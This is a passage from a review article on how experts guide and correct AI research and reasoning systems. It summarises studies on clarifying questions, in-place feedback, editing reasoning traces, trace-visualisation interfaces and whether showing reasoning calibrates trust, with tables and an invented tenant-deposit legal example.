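Questions during planning helped most, even though the model could ask only once then and three times during the research. This is the most direct evidence here that early guidance helps more than late guidance, but it concerns the user's preferences. An expert often can't correct a misread case or trial during planning, because the model hasn't read it yet.

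Two people also answered the questions for ten of the Gemini tasks. Their answers raised the score from 71.25 to 76.76, while the simulated user's answers raised it to 78.42. Real users may therefore gain less than the main results suggest, though ten tasks are too few to say how much less.

Feng and colleagues report the gain separately from the burden on the user, which they measure by how often the model asked questions and how long the questions and answers were. Grok 4.1 Fast gained 7.97 points while asking 1.08 times per task on average, and Llama 4 Maverick gained 10.96 points while asking 4.62 times. Longer exchanges can also raise costs. The estimated cost of a report by Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from $0.99 to $2.22.

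Counting questions is a rough way to measure burden, since timing and context also affect how disruptive an interruption is. A lawyer can immediately say which state she works in, but may have to reread a judgment before answering a question about its reasoning. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (2026) proposes limiting how much of the user's attention a system can use, and measuring that use by more than the number of questions. It also has people judge how burdensome the exchanges are.

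*AutoResearchClaw* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that adjusts when it pauses to consult the researcher. It pauses when its estimated uncertainty passes a threshold. Over time, it pauses more often at stages where she tends to overrule it and less often at stages where she usually approves. This saves her attention if she considers the work before approving it. But if she approves without reading, the system will consult her less often at the stages where she is missing errors.

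### Which changes researchers choose

A system that offers choices also has to pick ones worth offering. In *DRACULA*, Balepur, Hamada and colleagues (2026) studied this with 19 computer science researchers over five weeks. For each research question, a language model proposed eight actions, such as adding a section on datasets. The participants picked the ones they wanted, and a system based on Claude Sonnet 4 used those to write a report. The study recorded 8,103 decisions to accept or reject an action.

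The researchers most often accepted proposals to summarise key points (79.8%) and to compare papers or methods (77.4%). They were less interested in lists of tools and resources (58.6%) and in connections to other fields (48.6%). When they rejected an action, the most common reason was that it would narrow the scope too much. Other rejected actions were off-topic, missed the researcher's goal or went beyond what they needed. Only 19 rejections were due to the system's limitations.

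Their choices were also hard to predict. Balepur and colleagues asked GPT-5 to guess which actions each researcher would accept. It scored 0.68 when given the person's earlier choices, on a scale where 1 is perfect and random guessing scores about 0.5. Five months later, 18 of the researchers chose again for four of their own questions, and their new choices predicted the original ones about as poorly (0.67). Some had changed their goals, including one who had first wanted a new interpretation of a problem and now wanted solutions. A system that remembers a user's earlier choices may therefore still need to ask what the user wants.

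The researchers made their choices before the system wrote each report, so the study doesn't show what they would have changed during a run. Most of the actions also concerned what a report should cover and how to present it, so the results give little guidance on how to let a lawyer remove an overruled case or reject an inference.

### Guided and unguided runs

Only TSAssistant tested expert intervention on a medical task, which was assessing drug targets, not treating patients or conducting a systematic review. None of the tests focused on legal research. IDRBench covers 22 fields, but its main results do not separate out law or medicine. *InterDeepResearch* used academic, business, software and entertainment topics.

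Besides IDRBench, two studies compared guided with unguided runs, both using systems that conduct experiments and write scientific papers. *AutoResearchClaw* offers seven levels of human involvement, from none to approval of every step. Its developers compared these levels on ten machine-learning topics and report that intervening at a few important decisions, such as choosing hypotheses and reviewing the experiment's design, gave better results than either extreme.

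Ye, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing Agents for Autonomous Research and Human-in-the-Loop Refinement*, found less difference with their system, PaperClaw. They used Claude to judge a paper PaperClaw wrote alone and one it wrote under human guidance. Both scored 7.0 out of 10 according to the text, but the table gives the unguided paper 6.5. The papers were on different topics, so even a clear difference could have come from the topic rather than the guidance.

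Another unguided run stalled after a feasibility check and produced no measured results, and its draft scored 3.0. Ye and colleagues conclude that human guidance mainly improves the weakest runs. However, they do not report a guided version of the stalled run, so it is unclear whether guidance would have prevented the failure.

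## How a correction reaches the model's next answer

In most chat products, an expert who finds an error gives multi-turn feedback, which means she types a comment and the model writes a new answer with the old one still in the conversation. The new answer may repeat the error, or fix it but make something wrong that was right before. She can avoid some of these failures by editing the faulty text herself, but she has to know what it should say.

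### Correct comments that don't produce correct revisions

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *FEEDBACK FRICTION*, tested how well models use feedback that is nearly as good as possible. A solver model answered questions in mathematics, science and general knowledge. Whenever the solver was wrong, GPT-4.1 mini was given the correct answer, plus a full worked solution if one existed, and explained the mistake without revealing the final answer. The solver then tried again, up to ten attempts in total, and could see all its earlier answers and the feedback on them.

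The solvers were three Llama models and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with and without extended thinking (a mode in which it reasons at length before answering). Their accuracy rose quickly over the first two to four attempts and then levelled off. The team compared this plateau with the accuracy a solver would reach if it made full use of the feedback. The best models stayed 15–25% below that target on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, and 3–8% below it on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

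More detailed feedback helped. Llama 4 Maverick solved 73.3% of the AIME problems with GPT-4.1 mini's explanations, 26.7 percentage points more than when it was told only that its answer was wrong. But some errors persisted. On multiple-choice questions, the solvers often went back to one or two options that the feedback had already ruled out, even though they could have reached the right answer by trying each option in turn.

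The team used another model, o4-mini, to sort the problems that Claude hadn't solved after ten attempts. Depending on the task and the version of Claude, 62.8% to 100% of these were failures to use clear, accurate feedback. Most of the others involved poor feedback. These percentages cover only the unsolved problems, so they don't mean that Claude ignored most of the feedback it received.

The reason solvers get stuck remains unknown, but Jiang and colleagues ruled out several possible causes. They could not predict whether a solver would improve from its confidence in its first answer, the topic's popularity (measured by Wikipedia page views), or the number of reasoning steps the problem needed. Different models also got stuck on different questions, so the questions alone can't explain it. Making the solvers' answers more random helped very little. Discarding answers they had already tried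 helped more, but accuracy still fell short of the target.

The solvers date from 2024 and 2025, but studies from 2026 describe similar difficulties. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) compares revisions made with and without a comment on what was wrong. In its more natural examples, the comment raised the share of problems resolved from 70% to 89% for a large model and from 26% to 53% for a small one. Comments are therefore worth making, although the small model still left nearly half the problems unresolved.

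A better second answer doesn't prove that the model used the comment, either. *Chain-of-Experience for Continual LLM Improvement* (2026) credits feedback with 47.7% of the cases in which repeated attempts turned a wrong answer into a right one. Conversely, *Seq@K* (2026) found that a revision can address every comment and still fail because it breaks a requirement that the previous version met. This was less common on coding tasks than on tasks that, like a legal memo, have many separate requirements.

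The content of the comment also matters. Ray and Goyal (2026), in *Structured Feedback Improves Repair in an LLM Agent Loop*, had two small models play 50 text-based games while a program checked their moves. Compared with raw error messages, feedback that gave the location of an error, the value found there and the acceptable alternatives raised the success rate by 44 points for one model and 42 for the other. Without the alternatives, success stayed close to the level with raw messages. Legal research differs greatly from games with a fixed list of permitted moves, but a lawyer might still do better to name the right version of a statute than to write only that the citation is out of date.

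### Editing the answer in place

Choi, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *In-Place Feedback*, suspected that the old answers themselves were part of the problem. In their notation, multi-turn feedback looks like this:

$y_t = M(x, y_0, f_0, y_1, f_1, \dots, y_{t-1}, f_{t-1})$

Here, $M$ is the model, $x$ is the request, $y_0$ is the first answer and $f_0$ is the comment on it. For the third revision, the model's input includes three earlier answers and the comment on each. The conversation still contains the passages replaced in response to each comment, so the model has to identify them.

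In-place feedback removes the faulty text instead:

1. The expert edits the faulty passage in the model's answer.
2. She deletes any later text that depends on it and leaves the rest unchanged.
3. The model continues from the edited text and writes only what is missing.

Suppose the memo in the invented deposit dispute applies the statute as amended in July 2024. The lawyer changes the memo to apply the version in force in March and deletes the paragraphs on deadlines and penalties that relied on the amendment. The model then continues from her sentence, and the wrong version is no longer in its context.

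The team compared the two methods, without experts, on problems in mathematics, science, coding and logic. For most problems, GPT-5-mini received the correct answer and wrote a comment on the first serious error. For in-place feedback, it also turned the comment into an edit. A third version used the same kind of edit but sent the edited answer as a new chat message with the full history attached. This separated the effect of the edit from that of removing the old conversation.

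The table gives the share of problems solved by the last turn reported.

| Problems and model | First answer | Comment in chat | Edited answer sent in chat | In-place feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA, Qwen2.5-7B | 0.103 | 0.460 | 0.611 | 0.691 |
| GPQA, Gemma-3-4B | 0.056 | 0.270 | 0.516 | 0.532 |
| MATH-hard, Qwen2.5-7B | 0.550 | 0.862 | 0.858 | 0.928 |
| MATH-hard, Gemma-3-4B | 0.492 | 0.828 | 0.846 | 0.876 |

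In-place feedback did best in every row, but the source of the gain varied. On the science questions (GPQA), the edit produced most of the gain, even with the old conversation attached. On the mathematics problems, Qwen gained nothing from the edit alone and improved only when it continued directly from the corrected text.

The advantage could be larger or smaller for a real expert. GPT-5-mini is much stronger than the models it was correcting, and it wrote the replacement text in the edited versions, so part of the gain over plain comments may be its own work. But a careful expert might make better edits than GPT-5-mini did. Only 40.6% of its edits on MATH-hard were appropriate, and most of the rest repaired the error incompletely or left in text that depended on it.

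All the models were also small by current standards. The main tests used models with 4 to 8 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), and the largest model had 70 billion. The team saw the same trend in the larger models but could not test commercial ones, because most providers don't let users make a model continue from edited text. For now, a lawyer using an ordinary chat product may not be able to correct a model this way.

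### Counting what a revision keeps and fixes

A single accuracy score can't show whether a revision ignored the comment or followed it and broke something else. Choi, Lee and colleagues therefore use three measures, each of which compares one answer with the next:

- **Correct content kept** (the correctness-preserving ratio) is the share of correct items that are still correct after the revision.
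- **Flagged errors fixed** (the feedback acceptance ratio) is the share of errors named in the feedback that the revision corrects.
- **Unflagged errors fixed** (the correction through reasoning ratio) is the share of the other errors that the revision corrects.

Suppose the memo on the tenant's deposit makes ten claims, four of which are wrong. It mistakenly applies the amended statute, takes a repayment deadline and a penalty from that statute, and treats a case from the neighbouring state as binding. The lawyer flags only the choice of statute and the status of the case. She hopes the model will infer that the deadline and penalty must change too.

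One possible revision corrects only the two errors she flagged, so it keeps the deadline and penalty from the wrong statute. Another corrects the statute, the deadline and the penalty, but leaves the neighbouring state's case labelled as binding. It also introduces an error in the tenant's moving date, which was correct in the first draft.

| | First revision | Second revision |
|---|---|---|
| Correct content kept | 6 of 6 (1.00) | 5 of 6 (0.83) |
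| Flagged errors fixed | 2 of 2 (1.00) | 1 of 2 (0.50) |
| Unflagged errors fixed | 0 of 2 (0.00) | 2 of 2 (1.00) |
| Correct claims in total | 8 of 10 | 8 of 10 |

Both revisions end with eight correct claims, but after the first the lawyer has to trace the consequences of her own correction, while after the second she has to recheck claims she had already accepted. She couldn't calculate the last measure while working, because she would need to know about the errors she hadn't flagged.

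The team could calculate all three because they used logic puzzles with a single solution. In each puzzle, the model uses clues to fill in a grid showing, for example, who lives in which house and what they drink. A program flagged up to four wrong cells per turn and gave their correct values.

When feedback came as chat comments, the models kept more than 90% of their correct cells throughout. They became worse at using new comments as the conversation grew, though Qwen declined less than the others. They eventually fixed fewer than 10% of unflagged errors. With in-place feedback, they fixed more of the unflagged errors at every stage and more of the flagged ones in later turns, but a model still sometimes overwrote a correction when it returned to the same cell.

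The researchers also reran the chat version, showing the models only the latest answer and comment. The models kept less of their correct content, but two of the three fixed more errors that the comments had not flagged. The team suggests that a long history makes a model more likely to copy earlier content, whether right or wrong. An expert who starts a fresh conversation may therefore get a more thorough revision, but she should recheck the parts she had approved.

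Fifteen people also tried the methods, using Gemma-3-27B to summarise papers they knew well. Each had written at least one paper in English, which was the study's criterion for expertise. They rated in-place feedback above chat comments on all five questions, including whether the model accepted their feedback and kept correct content. The biggest difference was in fatigue. In chat, the model rewrote the whole summary each time, so participants had to reread all of it, and the model sometimes undid changes they had already accepted.

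Chat was better when participants knew what they wanted but not how to word it. Participants rated a mixed mode highest, and many used it to restructure the summary by chat and then edit the details. The study relied on participants' ratings and didn't measure whether the final summaries were more accurate.

### Editing the reasoning trace

If a product shows its reasoning trace, an expert may be able to correct the reasoning before the model writes its conclusion again. Sahnan, Dutta and colleagues (2026), in *CO-FACTCHECKER*, built a system that does this for fact-checking news and political claims. The model retrieves evidence, reasons about it and gives a verdict, such as "mostly false", with a short explanation. The expert reads the trace and comments in ordinary language. A second, small model then turns each comment into one of three edits:

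- It removes a reasoning step.
- It modifies a step.
- It adds guidance for the reasoning that follows.

The system discards the old verdict and has the main model continue from the edited trace. The new trace is

$t^* = t' + g + (r_1^*, \dots, r_m^*)$

where $t'$ is the edited trace, $g$ is the guidance, and $r_1^*$ to $r_m^*$ are the new steps. The edited trace and the guidance form a fixed prefix, so the model has to reason onwards from the expert's corrections. In one example, the model had relied on an unreliable source and confused a ban on assault weapons with a complete ban on guns. A comment in chat fixed only part of this, while editing the trace fixed both errors.

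Sahnan and colleagues also offer a mathematical argument for editing. Suppose the verdict depends on a false step $e$. Comments can only add to a conversation, so $e$ stays in view. The team assumes that as long as it does, the expected error $\mathcal{L}$ is at least some amount $\beta > 0$ above the lowest level possible without it:

$\mathcal{L}(s) \geq \mathcal{L}^{\star}_{\neg e} + \beta$

$s$ is everything in the model's context, and $\mathcal{L}^{\star}_{\neg e}$ is the lowest expected error once $e$ is removed. An edit can avoid the penalty by deleting $e$, which even a perfectly clear comment cannot do. This conclusion follows almost directly from the assumption. If a model could fully disregard a step the expert had retracted, $\beta$ would be zero and this argument for editing would fail. The argument also concerns the best possible edit, and the system's editor can choose a bad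 one.

In the main tests, GPT-4o-mini took the role of the expert and had access to the published fact-check. The main model was a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. The table gives F1 scores for choosing the right verdict from a fact-checker's own list of labels.

| | ExClaim (987 claims) | AmbiguousSnopes (172 claims) |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 0.17 | 0.23 |
| Comments in chat | 0.24 | 0.28 |
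| Chat, with instructions to edit the trace | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| Trace edited by the system | 0.28 | 0.32 |

Editing the trace clearly improved on the model alone. The evidence that it beats chat is weaker, because the 95% confidence intervals for the four-point gains (−4 to 12 points and −0.1 to 14 points) both include zero. Telling the model in chat to edit its own trace worked less well than giving it ordinary comments.

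The edited traces also matched the published fact-checks better than the traces from chat, by 13 points on ExClaim and 9 on AmbiguousSnopes. Much of this difference arose because a chat spreads the reasoning over several traces. When the researchers joined those traces and summarised them, the difference shrank to 4 points on both sets.

The advantage over chat was also smaller with larger models. On AmbiguousSnopes, it was 8 F1 points for a model with 14 billion parameters, 4 for one with 32 billion and 2 for one with 70 billion. If this trend continues, editing the trace may make little difference to the verdicts of the strongest current models, though it could still give the expert a clearer record.

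Five people, two from fact-checking organisations and three researchers, then compared the two methods on 14 claims. They preferred trace editing overall and found it less effort, but rated the practical usefulness of working with the model at only 3.3 out of 5. In one case, the editor misinterpreted a comment and changed the wrong thing, and the reasoning was then hard to correct. Participants also found that, with both methods, the model treated the retrieved evidence as complete. The system didn't search again in response to their comments, so a lawyer using a similar system could delete a bad inference but couldn't make the model find a missing case.

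*Vis-CoT* (Pather, Krasniqi and colleagues, 2025) lets users change the model's reasoning themselves. The system shows each step as a point in a graph, with arrows to the steps that follow. Users can flag a step as wrong, which leaves it visible; prune a step, which deletes it and everything that follows from it; or graft a step of their own after a valid one. After a graft, the system sends the model the valid steps up to that point, followed by the user's new step, and asks it to continue.

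In one arithmetic problem, the model correctly counted 98 legs on a farm's cows and chickens, then added two for the farmer. The user pruned that step, which left the right answer. In the deposit memo, a lawyer could prune the step that treats a judge's passing remark as the rule, then graft on the actual rule.

Pather and colleagues tested the system with 24 participants and Llama-2-70B, a model from 2023. Accuracy rose from 74.8% to 91.7% on school mathematics, from 79.5% to 94.1% on questions that require several unstated steps, and from 68.0% to 92.0% on planning problems. But users in the comparison group could only accept an answer or ask for a new one. Participants had backgrounds in computing or related fields and could probably solve many of the school problems themselves. The results therefore don't separate the benefit of the graph from the benefit of a capable person correcting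 the answer, and don't show that pruning and grafting work better than a chat comment.

*Deep Interaction* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, July 2026) compares editing with chat. Users edit the model's reasoning as they would a document with tracked changes. The system compares the two versions, then shortens the text before the edit, puts the edited text in bold, and removes most of what comes after, although it may keep the headings. It also hides numbers outside the edited text to make the model less likely to repeat its old calculation. Another model rewrites the result as a concise guide, and the main model answers the original question again with this guide attached. The main model doesn't have to continue from the edited text, so the method also works with commercial models.

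The model at first answered 54.2% of difficult science and mathematics questions correctly. Accuracy rose to 65.2% after one round of comments in chat and 80.4% after four. When the corrections were made by editing instead, it rose to 74.9% after one round and 86.7% after four.

| Model | Comments in chat | Edited reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 67.4% | 78.9% |
| Gemini 2.0 | 78.8% | 90.1% |
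| Claude 3.7 | 70.9% | 83.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 68.4% | 70.1% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 72.5% | 78.2% |

The smallest model gained least here, but the largest models gained least in the fact-checking tests. The two studies used different tasks and passed on the edit in different ways, so it isn't clear how the benefit changes as models improve.

Most of these corrections again came from a program with access to the correct solutions. In a check on 200 problems that the model had failed, university students' corrections led to 172 correct answers within four rounds, compared with 150 for the program's. Results from the program may therefore understate how much capable people's corrections can help the model.

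Zhou and colleagues list several limits. Users have to be able to find and correct the error. The reasoning has to be visible, which rules out systems that show only a final answer. Another model judged much of the output, which may have biased the results. The method also makes models follow corrections more closely, including wrong ones. If an expert inserts a mistake, the model may build an argument to support it.

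### How doctors revised answers to patients

*Editing with AI* (Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues, 2025) compared direct editing with written instructions in ordinary medical work. In June and July 2025, nine ophthalmologists at an Indian eye hospital answered 144 common patient questions about cataract surgery. They wrote some answers from scratch. For others, they started from a GPT-4o draft and either edited it themselves or wrote instructions for the model to carry out. Three doctors answered each question, each using a different method, and other doctors rated the answers without knowing which method had been used.

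| | From scratch | Direct editing | Written instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafts that doctors changed | – | 34 of 144 | 51 of 144 |
| Average time per answer | 52.0 s | 27.9 s | 46.4 s |
| Average time when the doctor made changes | 52.0 s | 50.2 s | 85.3 s |
| Answers rated harmful | 14 | 7 | 5 |

Answers based on a draft were much longer than those written from scratch and scored higher for accuracy, completeness and safety. Most of the time saved came from drafts that the doctors left unchanged. When they made changes, direct editing took about as long as writing a new answer, and giving instructions took longer. The 51 answers revised by instruction needed 134 instructions in total, and two needed seven each.

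Direct editing let doctors make precise corrections. GPT-4o had answered that surgeons don't put a needle in the eye, and one doctor rewrote the sentence to say that they do use needles for some steps. Another doctor dealt with the same error by telling the model to remove the first sentence. But the model carried out instructions incorrectly in five cases. In one, a doctor asked it to remove the third sentence and it removed the second. The interface highlighted every change and kept earlier versions, which helped the doctors notice and undo these mistakes.

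Instructions worked better for changes that affected the whole answer. With direct editing, a doctor who corrected one sentence had to find and correct any later sentence that repeated the point, because the model did not rewrite the rest of the answer, as it does with in-place feedback. Nine directly edited answers contained grammatical slips or informal wording, while those revised by instruction had none. Doctors rated instructions as the least demanding method, and the three who worked on their phones preferred them to direct editing.

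Many of the changes adapted a generally correct answer to local practice. GPT-4o's answer specified no food for six hours before surgery, which suits a general anaesthetic. Cataract patients usually have a local anaesthetic, and the doctors' rule was two hours. Doctors also replaced dollars with rupees and cut closing lines such as advice to consult a doctor.

Experts did not correct every error or every answer they disagreed with. One doctor would have told patients to wait two weeks before washing their hair, but he did not change a draft that said they could do so after one. He edited only where he strongly disagreed, and this answer was "not completely wrong".

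## Showing the model's reasoning, and what that does to trust

An expert has to find a faulty step in a model's reasoning before she can correct it, and reasoning traces are often too long to read closely. *RETRACE* (Felder, Miller and colleagues, 2025) cites an average of more than 15,000 tokens (words or parts of words) per mathematics question for one small version of DeepSeek-R1, an open model that shows its whole trace. Many users rarely or never read the traces. In *Interactive Reasoning* (Pang, Li and colleagues, 2025), this was true of 11 of the 16 participants, all of whom used chatbots more than once a week.

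Several teams have built interfaces that make a model's reasoning traces easier to inspect and change. People who try them generally report that they understand the reasoning better. There is much less evidence that these users catch more errors, and seeing the reasoning can also lead people to defer to a model when they have information the model lacks.

### Making a long trace readable

Felder and colleagues built ReTrace, a system that uses a second model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, to sort the lines of a DeepSeek-R1 trace into four phases: defining the problem, finding a first solution, checking and refining it, and giving the final answer. Within each phase, Gemini labels smaller groups of lines, such as a correction or an attempt at another approach, and it summarises every phase and group.

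Users can see the result in two views. One shows a block for each phase, which opens to reveal the smaller groups and then the original text. The other is a left-to-right timeline in which the length of each phase matches its share of the steps. The blocks make the structure clear but give a short phase as much space as a long one. The timeline shows the proportions, but a brief, important step can be too small to see or click easily.

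Eighteen people, recruited through a university mailing list, used both views and a plain-text version, with a different problem each time.

| | Plain text | Blocks | Timeline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of participants' summaries of the model's strategy (median, 0 to 2) | 1.0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Error in estimating how much of the trace was checking (median, percentage points) | 14.6 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
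| Found the step where the model became confident | 11 of 18 | 13 of 18 | 8 of 18 |
| Perceived workload (median, lower is better) | 20.5 | 12.5 | 15.0 |
| Judged the final answer correctly | 17 of 18 | 17 of 18 | 16 of 18 |

The largest difference was in estimating what share of the reasoning was checking, but this is little evidence of understanding, because both views displayed the figure. With the timeline, people were worse at finding the step where the model became confident than they were with plain text. The blocks significantly reduced perceived workload, and 17 of the 18 participants preferred one of the two views to plain text, but neither view made the tasks significantly faster.

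The last row matters most for an expert deciding whether to rely on an answer, but it leaves almost no room for improvement. The problems were easy to check without the trace. One asked how many hair clips someone sold in two months if she sold 48 in the first and half as many in the second. A physician can't check a diagnosis that easily, so we can't tell from the experiment whether either view would help her recognise a wrong one.

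Felder and colleagues nevertheless argue that showing a model's loops and repeated checks calibrates trust. Participants noticed the repetition, and on one problem 88.3% of the steps were checking and refinement. Some had more doubts about the answer after seeing the model hesitate, but most of the others said they trusted it more because they understood how it had got there.

### Following an error through the trace

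ReasonDiag is meant to help users find mistakes. Chen, Sritharan and colleagues (2026), in *When the Chain Breaks*, describe how it processes a trace:

1. It splits the trace into sentences and picks out those that make a checkable claim.
2. A language model identifies the earlier sentences on which each claim depends.
3. The system searches the web for evidence on factual claims. If the sources conflict, or it finds none, it flags the claim as an error.
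4. It translates inferences into formal logic, and a separate program tests whether each conclusion follows from its premises.

The interface shows the steps as circles along a line and marks suspected errors in red. Red arcs run forward from an error to the later steps that rely on it, and grey arcs run back from places where the model expressed doubt to the steps in question. In a more detailed view, a step that seems correct gets a red outline if it depends on an error. Users can click a flagged step to see the evidence against it or the premises it was supposed to follow from.

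One participant examined DeepSeek-R1's answer to a question about baseball statistics. The model had first given a figure and marked it as uncertain. Later in the trace it repeated the figure as fact, without having found any new evidence. It had also gathered statistics on another player who might have been the right answer, then dropped him without making the comparison. In the invented deposit dispute, a model might similarly "recall" a case about repainting and treat it as settled law 40 steps later. A lawyer who saw only the later step would have no reason to doubt the case.

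The error detection is much less reliable than the display might suggest. The researchers tested it on 13 traces in which ten people had labelled 1,171 checkable sentences by hand. Average recall, the share of real errors flagged, was 0.801. Average precision, the share of flags that were real errors, was 0.306, so about seven in ten flags were false alarms. Simply asking GPT-5 whether each sentence was wrong gave a recall of 0.658 and a precision of 0.432.

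Results also varied widely around the averages, and in four of the 13 traces fewer than one flag in ten was correct. Nearly half of the false alarms (44.48%) arose because the system wrongly flagged an early step and then flagged later steps that depended on it. Chen, Sritharan and colleagues prefer high recall because a missed error sends users back to searching the whole trace, while a false alarm only requires one check. This is reasonable if users check the flags, but a busy reviewer who finds that most of them are wrong may start to ignore them.

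Sixteen people from a local university then used ReasonDiag on two traces and rated it. On a seven-point scale, they gave it 6.25 for locating errors and 6.00 for judging whether an answer was correct, but 5.44 for showing clearly how errors spread. Some complained that the system marks a problem without helping to fix it. The report of these sessions does not describe any comparison with plain text or give the number of errors participants found.

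Chen, Sritharan and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't validated the design for legal argument, where it is often unclear what counts as an error. Legal analogies are a particular problem because they nearly always rest on unstated assumptions, and the logic check rejects any inference that does. A lawyer who compares scuffed paint in one case with worn carpet in another assumes that the material doesn't matter. The system might flag that step even if a court would accept it.

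### Changing the reasoning before the answer

Pang and colleagues' system, Hippo, lets users intervene while the reasoning is still appearing. GPT-4o reorganises a DeepSeek-R1 trace into a tree, with general topics branching into more specific ones. Users can add, edit, delete or regenerate any part of it, and the model then writes its answer from the edited reasoning. Hippo also stops at points where it estimates that knowing the user's preferences or circumstances would help. An early version stopped at every point, which took too much of users' attention.

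The 16 participants each considered two everyday dilemmas, such as whether to take over the finances of ageing parents who don't want help. They used Hippo for one and a plain-text trace for the other. They could also edit the plain text, so the comparison was fairer than one with an ordinary chatbot. They then rated each system out of seven.

| | Editable text | Hippo | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
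| Control over the reasoning | 4.19 | 5.75 | 0.003 |
| Making sense of the topics | 5.19 | 6.44 | 0.004 |
| Awareness of the model's assumptions | 4.69 | 6.25 | 0.012 |
| Confidence in their own decision | 5.06 | 6.06 | 0.049 |
| Satisfaction with the answer | 5.50 | 6.06 | 0.147 |
| Caution when reading the answer | 3.56 | 4.31 | 0.267 |

Participants felt more in control and more aware of what the model was assuming. The increase in confidence is borderline, especially as the researchers tested nine ratings and report no correction for multiple comparisons. After working through the tree, seven people became more cautious about the answer and seven became less cautious. One of those who became less cautious explained that they had put so much into the reasoning that they could trust the answer to reflect it. That trust may be sensible for a personal dilemma, but a physician who has corrected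 two steps of a diagnosis could also trust an answer that contains a third error.

The prompts for feedback mattered more than the freedom to edit. All the participants responded when Hippo prompted them, but they rarely changed anything otherwise. One said of the plain text, "I know that I can edit, but I don't know where to start." Another participant began to doubt the model's ability because it prompted for confirmation too often.

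Two participants later tried Hippo on their own work. One, a neuroscientist, asked how the brain consolidates memories, and Hippo stopped where the model had written that it was "a bit fuzzy" on a mechanism. The neuroscientist could see why it had stopped but didn't want to add anything. At a pause like this, the expert has to supply a missing fact rather than state a preference. None of these tests measured whether the answers were correct, and the dilemmas had no correct answer.

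*Criticality* connects each editable part of the reasoning to evidence. Chang, Srinivasan and Palani (2026) designed it after interviewing five professionals who make decisions from long business reports. The interviewees complained that chatbots cited a whole report without showing where the evidence was and didn't state their assumptions.

After the user uploads a report and asks a question, Criticality works through a fixed series of elements, including the goal, the assumptions, different points of view, a table of options and the likely consequences. The user can change each element before the system generates the next. For each assumption or inference, the system retrieves passages from the report and classifies them on a five-level scale from strong support to strong contradiction. Clicking a passage opens the report at that point. Coloured icons show how each element rates on nine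 standards, such as clarity, precision and fairness, and the system can propose a fix for any low rating.

If the report contradicts an assumption or gives it too little support, Criticality switches the assumption off by default. Only items that are switched on feed into the next element. The user can override the default, and sometimes should. Suppose the tenant's lawyer uploads a file that contains nothing about the age of the paint. The assumption that the landlord would have had to repaint anyway might start switched off, although it could be her client's best argument. The missing information is a reason for her to look for evidence elsewhere.

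Thirteen people made two document-based decisions, one with Criticality and one with ChatGPT 5 Pro, and wrote a rationale for each. Raters who didn't know which system each person had used judged the rationales written with Criticality to be better. Participants also found the reasoning easier to steer and repair in Criticality, and often preferred that system. Few of these studies make a comparison with a strong commercial product, as this one does, but the two systems differ in so many ways that the study can't separate the effect of the evidence links from that of the editable elements, the ratings or the table of options. A better rationale also doesn't necessarily mean a better decision. Criticality ends by summarizing the argument and its trade-offs, which may help people write a persuasive justification for whichever option they choose.

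### Finding wrong answers and fixing them

*Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Schröppel, 2026) tested whether a clearer trace helps people catch and correct a model's errors. Schröppel's system has the model write its reasoning as self-contained steps, each with a goal, the premises it uses and a partial result. Users can click a premise to see which earlier steps it came from. If they find a mistake in a step, they comment on that step. The model keeps everything before it and rewrites the rest, much as in the editing systems that correct a trace in place.

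The experiment used Llama 3.3 70B and school-level mathematics problems. Each participant saw four answers, two right and two wrong, and judged whether each was correct. When participants called an answer wrong, they wrote feedback and the model tried again. One group saw answers in the new format, and the other saw ordinary step-by-step answers. Schröppel analysed data from 80 of the 122 people he recruited, after excluding those who failed attention checks or repeatedly copied text from the problems.

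| | New format | Ordinary steps |
|---|---|---|
| Ease of use (out of 7) | 6.09 | 5.69 |
| Usefulness (out of 7) | 5.83 | 5.43 |
| Trust (out of 7) | 6.13 | 6.03 |
| Answers correctly judged right or wrong | 0.62 | 0.68 |
| Wrong answers that feedback fixed | 0.36 | 0.60 |
| People included in the last measure | 13 of 37 | 24 of 43 |

People who used the new format rated it significantly easier and more useful than others rated the ordinary format, but these were one-sided tests for higher ratings, which makes significance easier to reach. The new-format group did worse at spotting wrong answers and at getting the model to fix them, though neither difference was significant, and the comparison of corrections included only 37 people.

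Worryingly, the last measure covers so few people because many never recognised a wrong answer as wrong and were left out. This happened to 24 of the 37 people with the new format and 19 of the 43 with ordinary steps. Someone who guessed would be right half the time, so the overall scores of 0.62 and 0.68 are not much better than chance. Yet both groups rated their trust in the model at about 6 out of 7 after seeing it get half the problems wrong.

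Schröppel suggests that length may have cancelled out the structure's benefits. In a separate test of the model, answers averaged about 1,090 tokens in the new format and 345 in the ordinary one, because each step has to repeat its context so that it can be checked on its own. This is a problem for legal and medical traces, where the context might be a page of facts. Online participants solving arithmetic problems for a small payment may also check less carefully than a lawyer who has to sign the memo. But the experiment shows why ratings of usefulness can't replace a count of errors caught, and most of the other interface studies have only ratings.

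### When reasoning increases agreement

Calibrated trust is higher when the model is right and lower when it is wrong, so an interface that raises trust whether or not the model is right doesn't calibrate it. Suppose a lawyer reviews 100 memos, of which 80 are correct. These invented figures show how many she accepts with and without seeing the model's reasoning.

| | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
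|---|---|---|
| Correct memos accepted | 72 of 80 (90%) | 76 of 80 (95%) |
| Wrong memos accepted | 10 of 20 (50%) | 14 of 20 (70%) |
| Gap between the two rates | 40 points | 25 points |
| Right decisions in total | 82 | 82 |

Seeing the model's reasoning makes the lawyer agree with the model more often, but she makes the same number of right decisions as before. She accepts four more correct memos and four more wrong ones, and the wrong ones could matter far more to her clients.

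In *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, Chen, Gao and Liang (2025) tested what happens when a person knows something relevant that the model doesn't. They asked 752 online participants to act as hiring managers. A formula determined whether each candidate should be hired from ratings for education, experience and personality fit, and personality fit counted most. Participants first studied ten past decisions to work out the pattern.

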